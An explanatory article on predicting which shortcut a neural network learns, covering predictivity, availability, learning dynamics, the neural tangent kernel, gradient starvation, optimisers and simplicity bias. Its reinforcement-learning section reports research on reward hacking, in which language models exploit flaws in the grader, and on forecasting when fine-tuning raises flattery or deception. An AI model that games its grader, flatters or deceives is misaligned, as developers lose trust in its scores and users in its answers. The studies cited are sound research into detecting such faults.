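# Predicting Which Shortcut a Neural Network Will Learn

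## What a shortcut is and what it would mean to predict one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters using examples, but the examples seldom determine what the network will do on other inputs. A *shortcut* is a rule that fits the training examples but fails on other inputs where the intended rule would succeed. For example, a network trained to recognise cows from pictures of cows in meadows may respond to the grass and miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such failures. One was a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and could then predict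 pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's rate of the disease.

Researchers usually discover a shortcut after training, when the model fails. Fewer have studied whether they could predict the shortcut before training.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a small example from 4,000 drawn images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a single white star and half with a single white moon. Stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. The researchers then trained two networks to tell stars from moons. One was fully connected, meaning every pixel has its own connection to every unit in the first layer. The other was convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters all over the image, and in this design it averages the results across positions at the end.

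Both networks classified the training images perfectly. When the researchers then placed the shapes at random positions, the fully connected network's accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, while the convolutional network's stayed at 100%. The fully connected network had learned to classify by position, which worked for every training image. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account of the same work by three of the researchers in The Gradient, points out that position and shape are equally valid solutions to the training problem, even though only people find shape the obvious one.

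The convolutional network could have learned to classify the images by shape or by counting white pixels. Moons are smaller than stars, so both rules separate the two classes, and the moved images can't distinguish between the rules because moving a shape doesn't change its size. Telling them apart would require images with randomised sizes.

### Why training leaves the choice open

Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69. An optimiser changes the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over the training images.

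That average depends only on the outputs for those images. Two rules that agree on all of them have the same loss, however much they disagree elsewhere. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, put the point in terms of sets. Write θ for a complete setting of the parameters, D for the training data and L for the loss. The solution set is then

Θ* = {θ : L(θ; D) ≤ ε}

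for some small threshold ε. Suppose that every red object in the training data is a square and every blue object a triangle. The settings that classify all objects by colour lie in the solution set, and so do the settings that classify all objects by shape. No setting can belong to both groups, because a blue square forces a choice. A low final loss shows that training ended somewhere in the solution set, and gives no hint of where.

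The network's *inductive bias*, meaning the assumptions built into the learning process, determines which solution it learns. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. One much-studied part of it is simplicity bias, a general tendency towards simple functions.

Machine learning developers usually check a network by setting aside a random part of the data as a test set and measuring accuracy on it after training. This detects a network that has only memorised its examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because a random split carries the coincidences in the training data over into the test data. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) demonstrates this with a task of naming one of four shapes, each of which usually came with a particular texture.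 On test images where shape and texture matched, a small convolutional network trained in the ordinary way scored 0.894, and a second copy that saw random textures early in training scored 0.877. A developer with only these images would have picked the ordinary network. But on images where shape and texture conflicted, the ordinary network scored 0.056 and the second copy scored 0.812. The ordinary network did much worse than the 0.25 expected from guessing because a texture rule gives the wrong answer whenever the two cues disagree.

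D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general condition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They found evidence of this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Often, networks that differed only in their random seed, which fixes such things as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, scored alike on the ordinary test but differently on *stress tests*. Each stress test probes one specific aspect of behaviour. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures the degree of underspecification by counting the ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions on data from another source.

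When the random seed determines which shortcut a network learns, the best forecast anyone can make without running that seed is a probability.

### Predictivity and availability

The property that the designer wants the network to use is the *core feature*: shape, in the case of the stars and moons. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, describe the competition between core and shortcut features with two quantities. (Many papers write "spurious feature" for "shortcut feature". The terms are close to synonyms, though "spurious" more often suggests an accident in how someone built the dataset.)

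*Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the correct label in the training data. With two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and a feature whose value z is positive or negative, Hermann and colleagues define it as

ρ = Pr(label = sign of z).

A background that indicates the right label in 90 of 100 pictures has a predictivity of 0.9, and a useless one has 0.5. In the stars and moons example, position and shape both have a predictivity of 1.

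*Availability* is how easily a given network can extract and use a feature, regardless of the feature's predictivity. Hermann and colleagues set availability in advance, because inferring it only from what the network ended up using would be circular. In their artificial data, they make a feature easier to use by amplifying its signal, or harder by passing it through layers of nonlinear transformation. In images, they vary how many pixels an object covers. The networks they trained relied on the less predictive feature when its advantage in availability was large enough.

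Availability also depends on the network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimates it with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how a training step on one input changes the output on another. The paper tested photographs of cats and dogs in which the animal's colour was correlated with its species. Colour was more available than species in an image network with random starting parameters, but species was more available when the same network had first been trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes cats and dogs. The network also relied more on species after that training.

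How hard it is to forecast a shortcut depends on whether the network learns it because of its predictivity or its availability. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink may record judgments based on information that is absent from the image, so a predictor with the lowest possible loss has to use it. A forecaster could have predicted this shortcut from predictivity alone. When two features are equally predictive, or the shortcut is the less predictive of the two, the forecaster also needs some estimate of availability.

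### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The star-and-moon networks began with random parameters. Language models go through several stages, and a shortcut can enter at any of them.

*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. Later stages start from the features and tendencies the model learned in this one.

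*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues training on a much smaller set of example answers. It uses the same kind of loss as before, so it leaves the same kind of ambiguity. For example, a thousand flawed answers in one subject fit both "answer badly in this subject" and "answer badly in every subject".

In *reinforcement learning* the developer supplies no example answers. The model produces its own, a grader scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another language model. The shortcut here is reward hacking, which means earning high reward through a flaw in the grading. Because the model learns from its own answers, training can reinforce an exploit only if the model sometimes produces it, which matters for prediction. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 2,000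 examples, mostly its own correct solutions to mathematics problems with some known exploits mixed in. They then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning, with 256 answers per step and a second language model as the only source of reward.

### What counts as a forecast

Finding a pattern in the data that correlates with a label is not enough to predict a shortcut, because a trained model may not rely on that pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or neither. In MNLI, the word "never" raises the odds of the label "contradiction" by a factor of 2.86. *UNMASK* tested whether models use such patterns by editing them out of sentences while preserving the meaning, then checking whether the prediction changed. Of ten patterns that all correlated with a label, the language model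 BERT relied on nine and its close relative RoBERTa on six. No one could have predicted this difference from the correlations alone, since they were the same for both models.

A forecast must be made before the outcome occurs and be specific enough to turn out wrong. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask for the probability that fine-tuning a named model on a named dataset will raise the rate of a named fault, such as flattery or deception. They count the fault as having appeared only if the rise is statistically significant and exceeds the drift that harmless data cause in the same model. Before starting ten of their runs, Lyu and colleagues wrote down which exploit they expected to appear first and in what range of training steps.

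Forecasts of this sort can address different questions, and a method that does well on one may be no use for another.

*Which solution wins?* This is the question in the star-and-moon example, and most of the literature is about it.

Predicting when a shortcut will cause a failure requires a definition of when the failure begins. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained networks on handwritten digits with a coloured pixel in the corner that revealed the label. Monin dated the failure to the first step at which accuracy with and without the pixel differed by more than five percentage points, provided that the gap held for at least 81 of the next 90 steps. In many runs the two accuracies rose together for a long time before diverging, so knowing that the pixel would cause a failure was not enough to predict when.

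A network can mix rules, so a prediction can also cover how heavily it relies on each one. In the shape-and-texture experiment, the ordinary network followed texture on 87.9% of the conflicting images and shape on 5.6%, and gave some other answer on the rest. If a shortcut feature carries real information, even the best possible classifier would give it some weight, so Hermann and colleagues subtract that classifier's reliance on the feature from the network's. The result runs from −1 to +1, and zero means that the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the best possible classifier does.

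Methods differ just as much in what the forecaster gets to look at. The cheapest source is theory alone: the architecture, the statistics of the data and some mathematics. One could have predicted the convolutional network's indifference to position this way, since averaging over positions discards them. A forecaster can also take measurements on the starting model. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers per fine-tuned model, about 5% of what one reinforcement learning run consumes, to see how often each exploit already turned up. The most expensive source is a *pilot run*, a small or cheap training run made to forecast a different and usually larger one. *TuneAhead* (2026) combines features of the dataset with short probe runs, and forecasts a fine-tuned model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, with a typical error of 2.2 percentage points. (That is a forecast of a score. It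 leaves open which rule produced the score.)

Real methods mix these sources. Lyu and colleagues predict which exploit will come first using only measurements taken before reinforcement learning, but they predict when it will appear using a curve fitted to earlier completed runs. Monin's predictor doesn't fit this scheme because it uses signals from the run it is predicting. It is therefore an early warning, useful for stopping a run but not for deciding whether to start one.

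### The candidate list

Nearly all of these methods rank candidates that somebody has already written down. Lyu and colleagues rank 14 families of exploit, and Chen and colleagues work with 16 kinds of fault. If the network learns something that isn't on the list, no method of this type can have predicted it, and the methods' scores do not reflect this limitation.

In practice, a list of candidate cues may omit one that the network uses. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all indicated the label perfectly. The networks scored 100% on matching images, but none of the three cues was enough to explain that score, which suggests that the networks had also found a cue outside the list. Geirhos and colleagues tell an older story about laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour but were actually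 smelling the paint. A researcher could have ranked theories of rat vision perfectly without discovering that the rats were using smell.

Ravuru and Srivastava offer a partial remedy. They have a language model read batches of training examples, with the labels removed, and propose surface patterns as short yes-or-no tests in code. Statistical checks then discard the patterns that do not reliably go with a label. People no longer have to write the list, but it still covers only what a language model can notice and express as a test on text. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misbehaviour, without naming the kind, and leave this to future work. For now, detecting a shortcut after the model has learned it is more dependable than predicting it. Lyu and colleagues used a separate check, hidden from the model in training, of whether each answer was correct.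 Such a check can reveal an unlisted exploit by showing a growing number of wrong answers that the grader accepts.

### Scoring a forecast

Plain accuracy is a poor way to score forecasts of rare events. The fault appeared in about 22% of cases in Chen and colleagues' test set, so a forecaster who always said "no" would be right about 78% of the time. Three other measures are more informative.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose two shortcuts that appeared had forecasts of 0.9 and 0.4, and two that did not appear had forecasts of 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a shortcut that appeared with one that did not, and the one that appeared has the higher forecast in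 three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

*Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's, compares two orderings, such as the predicted and actual order in which exploits appear. It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to +1 for perfect agreement. If the predicted order is A, B, C, D and the actual order is A, B, D, C, the correlation is 0.8. When a higher risk score should mean an earlier onset, a good forecast produces a strongly negative correlation between score and onset step.

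The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

AUROC and the Brier score can disagree because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. The four forecasts above have a Brier score of 0.185. Halving them all leaves the AUROC at 0.75 but worsens the Brier score to about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 to every question. When events are rare, even 0.25 is easy to beat. With a base rate of 22%, a forecaster who knows only that rate and answers 0.22 every time will score about 0.17.

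## What the mathematics of training says about which feature is learned first

Predicting a shortcut from theory alone requires a model of training simple enough to solve on paper. The smallest useful model has two features, one weight for each, and no hidden layer.

### Two features that always agree

Let the correct label y be +1 or −1, and suppose every training example has the features x₁ = 4y and x₂ = y. Either feature reveals the label, so both have a predictivity of 1. They differ only in scale. The model's output is

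f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Gradient descent lowers the squared error ½(f − y)² by moving each weight against its gradient, which is (f − y)x₁ for w₁ and (f − y)x₂ for w₂. Since x₁ is always four times x₂, every step moves w₁ four times as far as w₂. If both weights start at zero, w₁ = 4w₂ throughout training.

Training ends when f = y, that is, when 4w₁ + w₂ = 1. Substituting w₁ = 4w₂ gives 17w₂ = 1, so w₂ = 1/17 and w₁ = 4/17. The larger feature supplies 4 × 4/17 = 16/17 of the output, and the smaller one supplies 1/17. A feature's scale affects its share in two ways, because it makes the weight grow faster and also multiplies that weight in the output. With scales a and b, the first feature's share is a²/(a² + b²).

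The weights (0, 1) and (1/4, 0) fit the data just as well as this solution, so the loss alone does not determine which one training reaches. The result depends on the starting point, because w₁ − 4w₂ never changes during training. If the larger feature is a shortcut that reverses on new data, the output becomes −16/17 + 1/17 = −15/17 times the correct label, and the model gets every example wrong.

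Scale plays the role of availability here, much as it does when Hermann and colleagues amplify a feature's signal. Scale also depends on the choice of units, so dividing x₁ by 4 before training would give an even split.

### Why a hidden layer spreads learning out in time

In the two-feature model, both weights approach their final values together, but adding a layer changes this. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinear step in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the deep network trains differently because each layer's gradient depends on the other layers' weights.

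Their solution starts from the correlations between inputs and target outputs in the training data. A singular value decomposition splits these correlations into independent *modes*. Each mode pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output, and its singular value s measures how strong the relationship is. Let u be the strength of that relationship in the network. With one hidden layer, u is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight, and if those two start out equal, it obeys

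τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. Solving for the time at which u reaches s/2 gives

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1),

where u₀ is the starting value. Take u₀ = 0.001. A mode with s = 2 is half learned at t = (τ/4) ln 1999 ≈ 1.90τ, and a mode with s = 1 at t = (τ/2) ln 999 ≈ 3.45τ. At the earlier of these times, the weaker mode has reached only about 4% of its final strength.

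A network with no hidden layer would follow τ du/dt = s − u instead, and every mode would be half learned at 0.69τ, whatever its strength. With a hidden layer, the extra factor of u makes a mode grow in proportion to what the network has already learned of it, so a small advantage in growth rate compounds.

The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, small starting weights, and modes that do not interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues found that it also approximated learning in linear networks with small random starting weights and in a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warned that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task.

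This solution assumes uncorrelated inputs, so it doesn't cover a shortcut that is perfectly redundant with another feature, because the two are perfectly correlated. It describes features that account for different parts of the output, and it predicts that the network will eventually learn all of them, or only the strongest modes if it has too few hidden units.

### Plateaus and sudden drops

In the example with s = 2 and s = 1, the summed squared error of the two modes starts near 2² + 1² = 5. It barely changes at first, then drops to about 1 as the network learns the stronger mode, and later falls to zero as it learns the weaker one. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau before each drop. With u₀ = 0.000001, the half-learning times become 3.63τ and 6.91τ.

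Each pause occurs near a *saddle point*, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. According to *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025), gradient descent begins near the saddle where all weights are zero, stays there for a while, and then leaves along an escape direction. If the resulting function is too simple to fit the data, training approaches another saddle with a lower loss, and the process repeats.

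Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this account to several designs, including convolutional networks and self-attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different positions in a text. They prove that wherever a narrow network can come to rest, a wider network of the same design has a matching resting point that computes the same function. A wide network can therefore pause at a solution that needs only one unit, then at one that needs two. A unit here is a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. On this account, a function is simple for a given architecture if it needs few units. (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity in bits instead.)

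Zhang and colleagues also find that these plateaus have two causes. In linear networks, all the units grow together, and the data determine which direction they grow in first, so a forecaster can compute that direction from the training set. In a simplified form of self-attention, one head outgrows the rest because its random starting weights were larger. The equation dv/dt = v² roughly illustrates this. If two units follow it from starting values of 0.02 and 0.01, the first reaches 1 at t = 49, while the second is still below 0.02.

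Changes to the network and the data affect the two causes differently. Making all the singular values equal removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in simplified self-attention. Adding heads to self-attention shortened the plateaus by narrowing the gaps between starting values, while adding units to a linear network had little effect.

For two-layer networks, there is a more direct way to compute what comes first. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, analyse networks that start from very small weights and use a smoothed version of ReLU, the function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Early in training, the neurons that matter line up with the directions v that maximise the size of

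G(v) = (1/2n) Σ yᵢ φ(v, xᵢ),

where n is the number of examples and φ is the output of a neuron with weights v. G depends on the data and not on the number of neurons, so anyone with the training set can write it down in advance. In the two-feature example, its size is greatest along (4, 1) and the opposite direction. A neuron pointing either way takes 16/17 of its input from the larger feature, as before.

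These results have limits. Large random starting weights usually remove the saddle-to-saddle pattern. Zhang and colleagues analyse the course of training only for two-layer networks, and offer simulations and a conjecture for deeper ones. Bantzis and colleagues analyse deep ReLU networks, but only the first escape from a saddle. They prove that in the fastest escape direction the later layers are close to rank one, so each passes on little more than a single combination of its inputs.

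### The neural tangent kernel

In a photograph, a feature such as "water in the background" has no scale that one could read off. The neural tangent kernel, which links training on one input to the output on another, offers a substitute. For two inputs x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output on x would change with each parameter.

The values of K for every pair of training examples form a matrix. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of outputs across the training set, and its eigenvalue λ sets how quickly the network learns that pattern. If K stays fixed and the loss is squared error, the remaining error along an eigenvector shrinks as exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. For example, if two patterns have eigenvalues 10 and 1, then at ηt = 0.5 the first has 0.7% of its error left and the second has 61%.

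K does stay fixed in the limit of infinitely wide networks. One can then calculate the whole course of training from the starting parameters and the data. In this limit, as *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work, the eigenfunctions of the starting kernel determine the network's inductive bias, and for common architectures they favour simple functions. (An eigenfunction extends an eigenvector from the training examples to all possible inputs.)

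*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* turns this into a measure of availability. Let g be the list of labels, each +1 or −1, that a candidate feature would assign to a sample of training examples. Its availability is

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The value is high when g lies mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. The researchers calculated it from 500 training images at a time.

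The formula cannot rank two perfectly redundant features. Such features assign the same label to every training example, so they have the same g and the same availability. In the star-and-moon data, for example, position and shape would tie. To separate them, a forecaster would have to include extra images on which the two features disagree.

### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

The paper's theory covers a linear network trained on unlimited clustered data, most of which carry the shortcut. Suppose 95% of the examples are in a cluster with the shortcut and 5% are in a cluster without it. Suppose also that the cluster centres lie at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions, and that the examples scatter around each centre with a variance of 0.1. The eigenvalue for each cluster's direction is the variance plus the cluster's share of the data, which gives 1.05 for the shortcut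 and 0.15 for the exceptions. The network learns the shortcut direction seven times as fast only because the shortcut is more common.

The researchers then measured availability in networks outside the theory. They used a two-layer ReLU network for handwritten digits with a coloured or patched shortcut, and a larger patch had higher availability, as expected. For photographs, they used a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two datasets. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. In all four datasets, the shortcut had higher average availability than the true label.

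This is weaker evidence for forecasting than it may appear. For the photographs, the researchers chose the "shortcut label" by hand after seeing how the trained network classified each group of test images. In Waterbirds, this label was positive only for a waterbird over water, and it agreed with the true label on 98.7% of the training images. Its advantage in availability after 1,000 training steps was 0.015, with a reported spread of 0.045 across five runs. The network's test predictions matched the shortcut label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82% of the time. In CelebA, they matched the shortcut label 95.3% of the time and the true label 95.1% of the time.

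The experiments fit the theory, but nobody used availability to predict in advance which shortcut a network would learn. The measure also rises as the shortcut's correlation with the true label rises, so it does not fully separate availability from predictivity.

### Gradient starvation

In the two-feature model, the smaller feature would have reached a weight of 1 on its own, but it stopped at 1/17 because the larger feature had already removed the error. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named the general effect *gradient starvation*.

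With cross-entropy loss, the gradient from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. In an untrained two-class network with p = 0.5, this factor is 0.5 for each example. Once p reaches 0.99, it is 0.01, one fiftieth as large. If a single feature can bring every example to that level, little gradient remains for learning the other features.

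Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a bound on how badly a rare feature can suffer. Suppose all examples of a class contain feature A and a fraction λ of them also contain feature B, while the other class contains neither. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. For an input containing only B, its confidence is then at most

1 / (1 + exp(−λ ln((1 − δ)/δ))).

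With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the network assigns the class a probability of at least 99.99% for each of its training examples but at most 72% for an input that has only B, even though B never appears in the other class. This happens because A's weight grows at least 1/λ (here, ten) times as fast as B's. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that each hidden neuron initially responds to only one class.

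The same researchers also brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats, then trained a standard network to tell them apart. It scored 100% on altered test images and 43.2% on untouched ones, which is worse than guessing.

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues describe the effect in terms of the neural tangent kernel. They treat each feature as a direction in the network's starting gradients, with its own strength. They prove that when two features affect some of the same examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes a very wide network, two classes and cross-entropy loss.

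A small change in the data can trigger starvation. In one demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two crescents of points in a plane, using both coordinates. Shifting the crescents slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, made the network ignore the vertical coordinate. It still ignored that coordinate after longer training and with several standard forms of regularisation.

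### Learning a feature first and relying on it at the end

Starvation can make a feature's early lead permanent, but only if that feature fits nearly all the examples. If the larger feature in the two-feature model is right only 95% of the time, while the smaller one is still always right, the only weights that fit every example are (0, 1). A fully trained model therefore ignores the larger feature.

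It still learns the larger feature first. Starting from zero, that feature's contribution to the output initially grows 14.4 times as fast as the smaller one's. The solution has a fast component with rate 16.8 and a slow one with rate 0.18. Once the fast component has died away, the shortcut contributes about 0.87 to the output and the core feature about 0.05, so the model gets all the conflicting examples wrong. It starts to get them right only at about t = 3.3, roughly 55 times the fast component's time constant, so a forecast for this model needs to specify when training will stop.

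Even unlimited training can leave an imbalance. In the clustered data above, scatter within the clusters makes the common cluster's early advantage last. The final weight on each cluster's direction is the cluster's share of the data divided by the direction's eigenvalue, which gives 0.95/1.05 ≈ 0.90 for the common cluster and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33 for the rare one. If the variance within the clusters falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the final weights become 0.999 and 0.98. They are then nearly equal, even though the common direction still trains almost 19 times as fast.

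The eigenfunction paper also reports a case where availability predicted the wrong feature. The researchers shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from random starting parameters. Its final predictions were closer to the background than to the true label, yet the background had consistently lower availability than the true label. The network had first classified every bird as a landbird, which was correct for 78% of the training images. Availability was higher for labels close to that first guess, so it failed to predict the network's later reliance on the background.

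A network can also learn a shortcut without letting it decide the answer. Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but matched it only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy. A modified loss that penalises large outputs, called spectral decoupling, gave 68.4%, where the best possible score was 75%. Both networks had learned the colour: on blank images with only colour to go on, each scored 9.4%. The second network had learned the shapes as well and gave them more weight. (The researchers used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty, so a developer without such data might do worse.)

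*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* disputes how general this remedy is. It proves for linear networks that, as the penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one squared error would produce. When the data form scattered, unbalanced clusters, that boundary still favours the shortcut. The two papers agree that cross-entropy can keep a network from learning a weaker feature, but differ on whether correcting the loss is enough when the data are unbalanced.

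A two-layer network's simplicity bias can grow stronger late in training, so longer training does not always help it learn the core feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov show this for data in which the label depends on two features jointly, under an assumption that they checked by experiment. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new data, and their experiments on paired images support this.

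### When the kernel moves

Calculations with a fixed kernel apply best to networks whose parameters barely move during training. Bantzis and colleagues contrast this *kernel regime* with regimes in which the network develops new features as it trains, and point out that some functions can be learned only in the latter. The size of the starting weights helps determine which regime applies. The theory of plateaus needs small starting weights, while the fixed-kernel theory needs weights large enough, or layers wide enough, for the kernel to stay nearly constant. A forecaster therefore can't simply apply both theories to the same network.

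One can still measure a real network's kernel at the start of training, but the measurement becomes less informative as training changes the kernel. Measuring it again during training would help, but the result would be an early warning rather than a forecast made before training.

### The optimiser can change the winner

The results so far assume gradient descent or its variant SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. Many networks train with Adam instead, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. In the original two-feature model, the gradient for w₁ is always four times the gradient for w₂. If we ignore the small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, Adam cancels that factor, so the weights grow equally and both end at 1/5. The larger feature's share of the output is then 4/5, down from 16/17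 under gradient descent.

Adam doesn't always reduce reliance on an easy shortcut, even though that suggests it would. In the two-crescent example, Pezeshki and colleagues found that switching to Adam did not restore the missing coordinate.

Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model, equalises learning more aggressively. It aims to set all nonzero singular values of a layer's gradient matrix to 1, so that strong and weak modes grow at the same rate. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version in a two-layer linear network. Each layer's weight on a mode grows in proportion to time t, so the product of the two weights grows as t² and reaches the mode's strength s after a time proportional to √s. Weaker modes therefore finish first, the reverse of the order that Saxe and colleagues derived for gradient descent.

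Earlier work had argued that SGD's simplicity bias makes it more prone to spurious features than Adam or Muon. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) made the comparison with Adam. Dragutinović and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, adding to each image a single pixel whose position revealed the digit. Either the digit's shape or the pixel was enough to classify the training images. At the standard pixel brightness, a convolutional network trained with SGD relied on the shape for longer, and mostly followed it when the two conflicted. The same network trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. SGD also did better than Adam.

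They then varied the pixel's brightness. Shape was the stronger feature when the pixel was dim, so learning the strongest feature first helped SGD. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned it first, and Muon reached higher accuracy on digits without the pixel.

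## Simplicity as a predictor, and how to measure it

Researchers can solve the equations of training only for small or idealised networks. For larger ones, they often use the rule of thumb that a network learns the simplest solution that fits the data. This rule of thumb predicts nothing without a way to measure simplicity. In the star-and-moon images, the position rule and the shape rule are both easy to state, so without such a measure, one could wait until after the experiment and call whichever rule the network learned the simpler one.

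*Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical study of an idealised method of prediction, adds to the difficulty by showing that every predictor corresponds to some way of assigning lengths to descriptions, and so has a simplicity bias of some kind. Finding such a bias in neural networks is therefore only a first step towards predicting which shortcut they will learn.

A forecaster needs a specific measure of simplicity that can be computed before the training run in question. This rules out some otherwise sensible proposals. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), for example, fits a polynomial to the function a network has learned and treats high-degree terms as complexity. Developers can penalise this complexity during training, but a forecaster can't measure it beforehand because there is no learned function to fit.

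### Counting parameter settings

One measure of simplicity uses the untrained network. If we draw all its parameters at random many times and note which function it computes each time, P(f) is the share of draws that produce the function f.

An artificial neuron with two inputs has few enough settings to count by hand if each weight is −1, 0 or 1 and the bias is −0.5 or 0.5. Each input is 0 or 1, and the neuron outputs 1 when the weighted sum plus the bias is positive, and 0 otherwise. Of the 18 possible settings, four compute "always 1", four compute "always 0", and the other ten each compute a different function. No setting computes the remaining four of the 16 possible functions, which include XOR (output 1 when exactly one input is 1). The constant functions have the most settings because many changes to the weights leave their outputs the same.

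In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) estimated such shares for networks that take seven bits and output one. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They measured a function's complexity, K, independently of the network by writing the function's 128 outputs as a string and applying a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which gives repetitive strings a low value. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had earlier found that P(f) falls roughly exponentially as K rises.

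Suppose that training behaves like drawing random parameters until a setting fits every training example. If two rules f₁ and f₂ both fit, the odds between them after training are then the same as before:

P(f₁ | data) / P(f₂ | data) = P(f₁) / P(f₂).

If a shortcut had ten times the core feature's share, the network would learn the shortcut in about ten of every eleven runs. Such a forecast would be useful, but the shares can rarely be measured. Mingard and colleagues drew 10⁸ sets of parameters for the seven-bit problem, so they would probably never see a function whose share is far below one in 10⁸. For image classifiers, they could estimate only how complex the random functions tend to be.

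Their best evidence that the bias matters came from changing it. In tanh networks, a wider spread of random weights produces more erratic functions. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with a spread of 8 made many more errors than networks with a spread of 1 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

The bias toward simple functions has to be strong because roughly 2^K functions have complexity K, so complex functions far outnumber simple ones. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and the network is about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. Mingard and colleagues measured something close to this with a spread of 1. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 50. With a spread of 8, the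 simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the network mostly produced complex ones.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the learned function would be. They multiplied the untrained network's probability of each complexity level by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training examples. Their predictions matched the main trends in sets of 1,000 training runs. However, the method doesn't predict which particular rule a network will learn, and it requires knowing the correct answer for every input.

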